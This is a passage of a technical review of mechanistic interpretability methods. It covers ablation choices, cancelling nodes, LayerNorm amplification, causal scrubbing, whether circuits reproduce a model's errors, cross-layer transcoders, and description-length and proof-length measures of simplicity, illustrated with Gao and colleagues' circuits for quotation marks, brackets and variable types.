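Drori's experiments are also weaker evidence about the circuits in the original paper because he used zero ablation instead of mean ablation. He chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. He later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes for the single-name task. At least one of the original circuits has also led to a correct prediction about the unpruned model. Gao and colleagues found that their circuit for counting nested brackets averages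 a signal over all preceding tokens. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal, and confirmed that long lists do mislead the full model.

### Cancellation

Pruning can reach a low loss but misdescribe the model by removing important nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose four nodes contribute +3, +2, −4 and +1 to the score of the right answer, so the model's score is 2. A search can keep the +2 node and zero-ablate the other three, because 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. The resulting circuit has the same output as the model with a quarter of its nodes, but the model's score depends on all four. The circuit omits the −4 node, even though removing only that node from the model would triple the score.

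The test misses this because it switches off all the leftover nodes together. If they were irrelevant, the score would be the same whichever of them a researcher removed. The table gives the score for every choice of leftover nodes to remove, with the +2 node always in place.

| Nodes removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| +3 | −1 |
| −4 | 6 |
| +1 | 1 |
| +3 and −4 | 3 |
| +3 and +1 | −2 |
| −4 and +1 | 5 |
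| All three | 2 |

Only two of the eight choices leave the score at 2, and two others make it negative, which could change the model's answer. Random ablation tries such combinations by chance and penalises a circuit for the harm they do. Adversarial ablation searches for the most harmful combination, which here is removing the +3 and +1 nodes.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial ablation to split up a model's weights rather than its nodes. The method writes each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model as a sum of simple pieces, trained so that only a few matter on any one input. It trains them against ablations chosen to destroy the model's behaviour, whereas an earlier version used random ablations. The paper's standard of "mechanistic faithfulness" requires every subset that contains the pieces that matter on an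 input to be sufficient to compute the model's output on that input. The one-node circuit in the example fails this standard because six of the eight subsets that contain it give the wrong score.

There are too many combinations of leftover nodes to try them all, since even twenty nodes allow more than a million. Random ablation may therefore miss the damaging combinations, and using an adversary to find them requires a separate optimisation, which adds computation. An adversary with too much freedom can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Making it choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs limits this, because it can't tailor the damage to each input. The circuits that pass would presumably also be larger. In the example, a circuit would need all four nodes to pass.

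### Amplification by LayerNorm

Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations with LayerNorm, which divides them by a measure of their overall size. (The models of Gao and colleagues use a simplified version.) Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the residual stream, which shrinks the divisor and so enlarges the contributions that remain.

For example, suppose that before the last LayerNorm, the full model's residual stream has size 20 and the support for the right answer is 2. LayerNorm divides the support by the size, which gives 0.1. A pruned circuit might keep only a tenth of the original support, 0.2, but if pruning has removed almost everything else, the size might be 0.5. The support after division is then 0.4, four times as strong as in the full model. The circuit looks sufficient although it has lost nine-tenths of the model's original support for the answer.

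Drori found that the residual stream was smaller in his pruned models. To stop the amplification, he ran the full model on the same text, recorded the number that each LayerNorm divides by, and used those numbers in the pruned model. With this fix, the circuit in the example would end with a support of 0.2/20 = 0.01, and the search would have to keep more nodes. In practice, freezing LayerNorm in this way made the circuits much larger at a given loss. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses the same fix to compare circuits in vision transformers.

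Freezing LayerNorm did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the larger of two models, circuits found with LayerNorm frozen did better on same-gender prompts than circuits found without freezing, but in the smaller model they did worse. This surprised Drori. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice of settings might explain the result. Random and adversarial ablation may make freezing unnecessary, since they leave many of the other nodes switched on.

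### Causal scrubbing

Whether a circuit appears faithful also depends on what replaces the activations outside it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports an example with a circuit for refusing harmful requests. When the test swapped in activations from a contrasting prompt, the circuit recovered 85 per cent of the difference in refusal between harmful and benign requests. When the test cut the circuit off from the surrounding computation, the same circuit shifted towards compliance. A faithfulness score that can't go below zero would have recorded this reversal as an ordinary failure.

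Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes replacing the activity of a supposedly irrelevant node with its activity on another, randomly chosen input. Calling a node irrelevant usually means that its activity carries no information about the task, even if later layers work properly only when it stays within its normal range. The random replacement keeps the node's usual range and variation but breaks any link with the right answer. Setting the node to zero or to its average tests a slightly different model, in which the node never varies.

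The method applies this to a complete hypothesis about what the nodes represent. One of Redwood Research's examples is a model that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D checks whether either is, while the third number and node C don't matter. It permits two kinds of replacement:

- A node can take its value from any input on which it should represent the same thing. The first numbers of (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both greater than 3, so A's activation on one can stand in for its activation on the other.
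- Anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take its value from any input at all. This covers C, and also the influence of the second and third numbers on A.

Causal scrubbing works back from the output along every path to the input, making as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should barely change. The procedure would scramble the queries and keys that the uniform-attention explanation of Drori's pronoun circuit treats as irrelevant. If the full model depends on finding the name, this would show that the explanation is wrong.

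Causal scrubbing also has gaps. It takes all the irrelevant inputs to a node from the same substitute text. So if the contributions of the +3, −4 and +1 nodes in the earlier example varied but summed to zero on every text, they would still sum to zero after scrubbing, and the one-node circuit would pass. Random ablation would reject that circuit. Which result is right depends on whether we count three nodes that always cancel as part of the mechanism. Redwood Research also concedes that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis, since it checks only whether activations are interchangeable where the hypothesis implies they should be.

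The larger drawback of causal scrubbing is its strictness. The circuits of Gao and colleagues don't meet the full standard, and they pass even the first kind of replacement on only some tasks. Gao and colleagues still think that full confidence in a circuit will need some variant of causal scrubbing. Drori thinks the method is on the right track but may be too strict. A broadly correct hypothesis can fail because it is wrong about how strongly a node fires, so after a failed test it is unclear how much of the explanation to discard. Someone also has to write the hypothesis, because a pruning program doesn't produce one.

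### Errors the circuit doesn't make

A simpler test is whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to several published circuits and circuit-finding methods. Much of its evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and a task in which a sentence names two people, repeats one name, and stops where the other should come next. After "Sara and Courtney went to a shop, and Courtney gave a bone to", the next word should be "Sara".

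GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model more than 99 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Under mean ablation, the circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of the wrong ones. Picking one of the two names at random would match about half the wrong answers. The circuits usually gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one, so they are a better description of a way to do the task than of GPT-2 itself.

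The pattern also appears when errors are common. On a set of science questions, the model Gemma-2 was wrong on 38.4 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1 per cent of the model's edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of its right choices but only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. Part of the gap on such tasks arises because models tend to be wrong on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the model's choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several gaps on the science questions shrank, but those on the two-name task remained. One circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, however, reproduced errors slightly better than right answers.

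The researchers could partly trace why the circuit failed to reproduce the model's errors. They took the best-known circuit for the two-name task, which has 26 attention heads, and searched for omitted heads that would restore those errors. On new prompts, adding heads at 63 positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3 per cent.

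Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. Replacing that information with what the heads would have read from the word "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original circuit describes how GPT-2 handles names and leaves out the influence of the bone, so it does not explain why the model sometimes picks the wrong person. The extra heads more than triple the head count, so here the original circuit's compactness came at the expense of explaining the errors. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

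### Several circuits for one mechanism

Drori's pruning runs found circuits that behaved differently on new prompts. Conversely, circuits can look different but do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Given A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C again, the model has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data.

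The models seem to copy rare and common tokens by the same mechanism, even though the circuits found for them had different edges and those for rare tokens were larger. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped on the others, and a core of edges shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated runs on tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits that did the same job. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests found separate mechanisms in them.

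If a model has several redundant routes, a search for a small circuit has to drop some of them, and tiny differences in the data can determine which ones it drops. The resulting circuit may be one of several real routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. Their tests could have missed very small differences and did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

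They also found a problem with how researchers score circuits. Many studies select particular edges but test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the selected nodes left in place. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a study counts only the selected edges, its reported size and accuracy belong to different circuits. Gao and colleagues avoid this because they prune whole nodes and count every edge that remains between them.

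### Skipped steps

A preference for small circuits can also remove intermediate steps. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one block of neurons, using a few active features out of many. Researchers at Anthropic, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, combine transcoders into a "replacement model" and study it in place of the original. In their cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can write to that layer and all later ones, so it doesn't have to be repeated at every layer. This makes the circuits smaller.

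*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this tool on a tiny network with a hand-built mechanism. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly but had no active features at the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the answer true. Those features wrote the final answer, skipping the second step. In the real network, removing the single neuron in the second layer destroys the answer. An ordinary transcoder, which can write only to its own layer, recovered both steps.

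The training objective rewards the shortcut because it penalises active features, and once a feature is active at an early layer, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty. Some versions also penalise the length of the vectors a feature writes, but they join the vectors for all layers into one before measuring the length. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3. If nine separate features each wrote one of those vectors, the penalised lengths would add up to 9.

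The researchers found signs of the same bias in real models. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. The researchers also studied how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, at the point where "sell" follows a list of verbs. In the ordinary transcoders, features that favour present-tense verbs in general worked together with features for words about selling. Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell" in the real licence, and shifted its predictions towards participles such as "publishing" and "printing" in a made-up one. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation.

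Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the cross-layer account might be right. The steering result is evidence against it, because the model responds to features that the cross-layer circuit lacks. The toy network is firmer evidence, but it has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may not be feasible for a task with many more. The researchers think the most promising fix is to measure the length of each layer's vector separately, so that nine vectors count as 9, but they had not tried it. A commenter who had experimented a little with it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were distributed across layers.

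## Other measures of simplicity: nodes, description length and proof length

The cross-layer transcoder skipped a step because the shortcut incurred a smaller training penalty. Any measure of simplicity similarly favours some explanations over others, depending on what it counts. Gao and colleagues counted edges in their weight-sparse models. Other researchers have counted nodes, the bits needed to describe a mechanism, or the operations needed to prove that a model works. These measures sometimes rank the same two models in opposite orders, so they can't all track how well a person understands the models.

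### Nodes instead of edges

Someone reading a circuit has to work out what each node represents, which is a reason to count nodes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* compares the two counts in vision transformers that classify photographs. The study removes 70 or 90 per cent of the weights of DeiT-III, a dense model, and retrains the rest to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", it searches for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to that class. All other nodes stay at their averages.

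A circuit can be smaller because it copies its model less well, so the study trims the circuits for each class until they all agree with their own models equally often, after correcting for agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because a heavily pruned model may rarely answer "alligator", and a circuit that never gave that answer would agree with the model most of the time.

The pruned circuits look much simpler than the dense ones when measured by number of weights, almost entirely because pruning removes weights from the whole model. They have about 3 times fewer weights at 70 per cent sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90 per cent. The dense circuits use 22.8 per cent of the model's weights on average. At 70 per cent sparsity, the circuits use a similar share of the remaining weights, 24.2 per cent, which is 7.3 per cent of the original number. At 90 per cent sparsity, they use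 2.5 per cent of the original number.

Circuits in the pruned models have slightly more nodes than those in the dense model. A dense model's circuit has on average 15.0 per cent of the model's 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. In the four models pruned with the study's main method, circuits have 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more, or roughly 420 to 620 extra nodes. Retraining explains part of the increase, since a dense model retrained without pruning also ended up with slightly larger circuits.

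The increase may also come partly from how the study tests circuits. Pruned models are fragile, so they may need more nodes switched on to keep working. With a random tenth of the nodes set to their average activations, the dense model kept 76 per cent of its accuracy, the 70-per-cent-sparse models about half, and the 90-per-cent-sparse models almost none. When nodes were instead given their activations on other images, the increase in node count was no longer clear for a 90-per-cent-sparse model. But no setting made the pruned circuits clearly smaller, so the evidence that pruning fails to reduce the node count is stronger than the evidence that it increases it.

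There is good evidence that the circuits contain what each class depends on, although 11,000 nodes are too many for anyone to read. In a separate experiment, the study pruned 70 per cent of the weights without retraining, then restored some of them. Restoring weights inside a class's own dense circuit undid 93 per cent of the damage, summed over classes, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42 per cent. Accuracy on alligators, for example, fell from 92 to 48 per cent after pruning and returned to 92 when weights in their circuit were restored.

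These results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues, who trained their models to be sparse. *Sparse but Not Simpler* suggests that a model can organise its computation around sparsity during training, whereas later pruning only removes weights from an existing computation. The study did not test this by training a sparse vision transformer from scratch. It does show that a circuit can lose eight-ninths of its weights and still have just as many nodes to interpret.

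### The choice of units

A node count also depends on what researchers choose as nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a dense language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers described the same layers of neurons in two ways, using as nodes either each neuron's activation or each channel of the layer's combined output as it enters the residual stream. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output channels.

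Arora and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Nothing comparable ties features to individual output channels.

Earlier comparisons treated the output channels as neurons and found them much less sparse than the latents of sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, and estimated each neuron's contribution with a better method. This method freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their values for the current input, so that one backward pass through a linear approximation gives all the estimates. With both changes, keeping only about 200 neurons active preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing those neurons' activations with their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder latents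 were no smaller at the same quality.

Counting connections (edges) changes the measured size again. On the same task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80 per cent of the preference. Whether this circuit is small depends on whether a reader has to understand each connection or only each neuron.

Even 200 neurons may be too many for a person to understand. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They picked out by hand 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, which supports that label, but changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer. The 23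 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily.

### Description length

Counting nodes or edges treats every part as equally hard to explain and ignores patterns among the parts. Description length, the number of bits needed to write down the whole mechanism, is meant to correct both problems. It comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the shortest description of some data is the best one.

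Choosing one item from N equally likely items takes log₂N bits. If the edges of the 9-edge circuit for closing quotation marks come from a million possible weights, naming one weight takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits, and naming nine in order takes about 179. The order doesn't matter, and nine edges can appear in 9! = 362,880 orders, so naming the set takes log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 fewer bits, or about 161. Storing the weights' values at 16 bits each adds 144 bits, for a total of about 305.

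The description length of a circuit depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a model has a million weights, only 1,000 of them are nonzero, and the reader has a list of those 1,000. Specifying a circuit of nine nonzero weights then takes about 71 bits, compared with 161 without the list.

Description length measures simplicity better than edge count when a circuit has a repeating pattern. For example, 400 edges might lie along a diagonal in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of possible weights, so that each channel connects to the next neuron in line. Specifying 400 arbitrary edges in this grid would take about 5,100 bits. Specifying the diagonal takes about 30 bits for its starting row, starting column and length, plus the bits needed to state the rule.

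Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to sparse autoencoders, judging an explanation by the number of bits needed to describe its latents. This can give a different ranking from counting active latents. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 latents, of which 50 are active on some input. Each active latent takes 14 bits to name and, say, 8 bits for its strength, which makes 1,100 bits in total. A second autoencoder has about 16.8 million latents and needs only 40 of them. Each takes 24 bits to name and the same 8 bits for its strength, which makes 1,280 bits. The second autoencoder is sparser but gives a longer description, even without counting the explanation of what its 16.8 million latents mean.

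### Splitting up the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used description length to decide how to divide a network into parts. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, they note, but needlessly long and full of polysemantic units. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the network's weights as a sum of components and trains the components to meet three conditions:

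- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** on any input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

A component can spread over many neurons and several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in scattered weights, the method should collect those weights into one component, which the network needs only on inputs that require that fact.

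The method measures machinery by the rank of its matrices. A matrix of rank 1 detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. Each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so 2,000 numbers can specify a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has a million entries. For each input, the method aims to minimise the total rank of the active components across all layers. For example, if an input needs one component with a single rank-1 matrix and another with a rank-2 matrix in one layer and a rank-1 matrix in the next, the total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Because rank changes in jumps, training uses a smooth substitute.

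Rank and edge count can disagree sharply. A rank-1 matrix may have a million nonzero weights, which makes it as simple as a nonzero matrix can be by rank but very complex by edge count. Rank can also overstate complexity. A diagonal matrix with 400 equal nonzero weights has rank 400, although one sentence describes it.

The method finds which components an input needs by estimating each one's influence from gradients. It keeps the k most influential and trains them to reproduce the output on their own. Braun and colleagues tested it on three toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons, and it recovered the mechanisms with small errors. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, add that the method works only for a narrow range of settings, that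 nobody would know the right k in advance for a real model, and that gradients often give poor estimates of a component's importance.

Their replacement splits every matrix into rank-1 pieces, which removes the need for a separate simplicity penalty. For each piece, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on the current input. During training, the method multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 0 may lose any fraction of its strength and a piece with g = 1 stays intact. A penalty pushes every g towards 0 while the output has to stay the same, so g should remain high only for pieces the original network uses. This method succeeded on toy networks that the earlier one could not handle. The researchers still had to group pieces into larger mechanisms by hand, which was easy only because they knew the right answer.

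Bushnaq and colleagues later scaled the approach to the 67-million-parameter language model, using adversarial as well as random ablation. The resulting decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use across the model, of which 205 are needed for an average token. The description for each token is longer than that count suggests, because stating which 205 pieces are active takes about 1,440 bits and the pieces themselves contain more than 300,000 numbers. The description is also incomplete. When the model runs on only the pieces marked as important, it predicts text only about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training compute.

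Bushnaq and colleagues also found cases where a low count hid complexity. Some rank-1 pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the incoming signal was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Because a single rank-1 piece could do both jobs, the original objective did not favor separating them. The researchers added a penalty on how often each piece is used, which encourages splitting such pieces.

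They also describe an extreme case in which someone invents a separate component for every training input, each constructed to give the right output on that input alone. Every input would then need exactly one component, and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the components would form a giant lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Requiring that the unused components can be removed in any combination excludes this solution, because a component invented for one input would interfere with the others. This requirement is a test of faithfulness, and it makes the short description informative, because length alone would not have exposed the problem.

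Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, and they call the length of the parameter description "merely a proxy measure" for this. They know of no principled, general measure of how computationally simple a piece is. Even with a perfect measure of length, a short description might not be understandable. A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes, but a person can't read it. Description length could track human understanding only if the description used a language that people find natural, and none of these methods specifies one.

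### Proof length

An explanation can also be judged by what it allows someone to prove. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Without such an explanation, someone has to test every possible input. Understanding the model lets them skip most of the tests, so a shorter proof should reflect more understanding.

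A proof based on an explanation that misdescribes the model can give a weak guarantee, but not a false one. The proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out. This resembles adversarial ablation, but a proof must cover every harmful possibility, including those an adversarial search might miss.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no neurons, and on average they get 99.92 per cent of inputs right. They all work in much the same way. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the inputs hardly matters.

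Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this type, and a record of that calculation on a particular model's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues approximate the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation. They wrote 102 proof strategies, which use different amounts of the explanation.

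The longest proof consists of running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A much shorter one relies on how attention averages its inputs. Suppose the input is 5, 17, 40, 23. If the model picks 40 from every list made only of 40, 23 and copies of 5, and also from every list made only of 40, 23 and copies of 17, it must pick 40 from this input too. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. They replace the matrix behind the attention scores with a simple approximation and bound the error.

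The table gives average results for five strategies, named after how the computation they require grows with vocabulary size or after the matrix they simplify. The researchers use "unexplained dimensions" to measure missing understanding. This is the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proven | Approximate unexplained dimensions |
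|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Low-rank attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Quadratic attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

Overall, the shorter proofs leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which fits the idea that understanding shortens proofs, but their accuracy guarantees are also weaker. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and still guarantees 95 per cent accuracy, while the next large cut in length lowers the guarantee to 70 per cent. A proof's length means little without the accuracy it guarantees, since even an empty proof shows that accuracy is at least zero.

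The quality of the explanation also affects the guarantee. Among proofs that use the same simple approximation of the attention matrix, the proven accuracy tends to be higher for models whose real matrix is closer to the approximation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the approach as a way to grade any causal account of a model. A verifier program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance, so researchers can compare explanations by the strength of the guarantee and the amount of computation the proof requires. The paper also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

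This still doesn't show that a shorter proof gives a person more understanding. The low-rank proof in the table is about twice as long as the sub-cubic one but leaves half as many dimensions unexplained, so the researchers' own measure of understanding doesn't always improve as proofs get shorter. That measure is a count of parameters, and nobody tested whether reading the proofs helped people predict the models. The researchers worked out by hand how the models operate before using that knowledge to write proofs, so their results are better evidence that understanding can shorten a proof than that shortening a proof produces understanding. They found some signs of the latter. For example, a proof lost little when it treated one part of the model as constant, which revealed that the part barely varies with the input. But they say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

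The main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is noise, the many small effects in real networks that have no apparent structure. Suppose that 100 parts each add an error of size 1, with unpredictable signs. The errors usually partly cancel, leaving a total of about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they tried to simplify each of the matrices that combine to produce the attention scores. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out solves the problem but makes the proof longer.

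They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of worst cases. They also suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, a person could understand a model's algorithm well and still have no short proof that the model performs well.

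## What it means for a person to understand a circuit

Understanding is something a person has, so testing it means checking what the person can do. Counting edges, bits or proof steps doesn't test it, because a program can do the counting without anybody understanding the network. Ylikoski (2009) argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that understanding is an ability, not a feeling or a mental event. Someone who understands a thing knows how its parts depend on one another, so they can work out what would happen if something were different. They can show this by controlling the thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it to others. All three abilities come in degrees, so a mechanic who can repair more kinds of fault understands engines better, other things being equal.

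Researchers can inspect and alter every part of a neural network, which allows a finer division. A person who fully understood a circuit could:

1. say what each part represents;
2. state the algorithm that the parts carry out together;
3. predict what the model will do on new kinds of input;
4. change the model's behaviour on purpose;
5. do all of this beyond the task for which researchers extracted the circuit.

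People can have some of these abilities without the others. Someone might know what every node represents but not how the nodes combine. Someone else might predict a model's behavior well from long experience but be unable to explain it. Ylikoski accepts this as tacit understanding, but thinks science also requires people to state the principles behind their predictions.

There is some dispute about whether understanding requires the third ability, making new predictions. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, argue that novel prediction is not a reasonable condition even for ideal understanding, which they say requires accuracy and intelligibility, among other things. If they are right, a person who can't make new predictions may still understand a circuit. Predictions are still useful evidence of understanding, because an explanation devised to fit a few prompts will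 often fail on others.

The first ability needs a standard for when a label is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the pattern misrepresent the property. If a channel is correctly labeled "double quotation mark", then by the third condition, setting the channel to its value on double-quoted text should make the model treat a single-quoted string as double-quoted.

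Gao and colleagues read three of their circuits by hand, and the resulting explanations go different distances down the list.

### Closing quotation marks

The simplest circuit chooses between single and double quotation marks. In the prompts, every string opens straight after a parenthesis, as in print("hello"), because the tokenizer always turns that parenthesis and mark into a single token. One residual channel is active for the single mark and another for the double mark. If we call their values s and d, two neurons in the first layer do roughly this:

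- The detector computes d + s, which is positive for either kind of mark.
- The classifier computes d − s, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the end of the text is a positive constant, so the head attends to where the detector is active and copies the classifier's value from there. The model closes with a double quotation mark if that value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

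Gao and colleagues tested the simplification of treating the query as constant. Fixing it at a constant on all pretraining text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. A constant therefore preserves most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

This explanation covers the first two abilities, and Gao and colleagues say they are confident in it for these prompts. It is also precise enough that a reader can derive predictions they don't report testing. Suppose a double-quoted string contains a line of code with a parenthesis followed by a single quotation mark. The head should then attend to two tokens with equal keys and opposite values, which would cancel, and the model would not reliably choose the correct closing quotation mark. If the model still closed such strings correctly, the explanation would be incomplete.

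It is less clear how far the labels hold outside the task. On the full range of pretraining text, some of the nodes kept exactly one meaning and others did not. Gao and colleagues show as their example the node through which the head writes its result, which they say they picked because it was unusually clean. Its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere.

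### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to end a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested inside another list. Gao and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Detect: an opening bracket activates three residual channels, which mark the token as a bracket.
2. Average: an attention head in layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over the text so far. It therefore brings back the average of the bracket signal, which it writes to one residual channel.
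3. Threshold: a head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. The head has an "attention sink", a fixed alternative that absorbs its attention unless the query is strong enough. Only nested lists produce a strong enough query, and the head then signals for two closing brackets.

The researchers call the averaged signal "list depth", but by their description it is closer to the density of opening brackets, and the difference can be used to fool the model. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the model writes two closing brackets whenever the average exceeds 0.15.

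| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |

Gao and colleagues produced both kinds of error. When they put an unmatched opening bracket in a code comment, the model closed the flat list that followed with two brackets. They also made nested lists very long, and the unpruned model closed them with only one bracket. The second error closely followed the strength of the depth channel, as expected if dilution of the average causes it.

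Long lists also misled dense models of similar capability, so the researchers conclude that the weakness isn't peculiar to weight-sparse models. The result is also some evidence that dense models take an average on this task, although they might lose track of a long list for another reason. The researchers report this shared weakness only for long lists, not for stray brackets in comments.

Of the three cases, this one best demonstrates the third and fourth abilities, because the researchers predicted two failures and could cause them at will. However, the description is less complete than the one for quotation marks. It leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, and the researchers call themselves only "reasonably confident."

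### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit is for the set-or-string task, where the right continuation depends on a variable's type. In the version the researchers analysed, the variable is always called "current". The token that reveals the type doesn't contain the variable's name, so the model can't find that token by searching for the name directly.

Gao and colleagues believe that the model finds the variable's type in two hops. When the code creates the variable, an attention head in layer 4 copies its name onto the token for the set or string. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the token carrying that name and copies the type from it.

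The researchers describe this circuit as only partially interpretable. OpenAI says that partial explanations of its harder circuits still predict the models' behaviour, but the paper reports nothing for this circuit comparable to the two bracket failures. Because the task always uses the name "current", a head that attended to any token with a name attached might do as well as one that matched the name. Testing whether the model gives each name its own type in code with two variables, one a set and the other a string, could help show which kind of head it has.

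### Reading a circuit without its task

In all three cases, the researchers began with a circuit they had pruned for a set of prompts. They hope that people will one day find circuits by starting from a recognisable node and following its edges, with no task in mind. To judge how realistic this is, they counted all the edges between each circuit's main components and the rest of the network, including those the circuit doesn't use.

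| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network | Researchers' view of reading it without task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 4 | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Optimistic |
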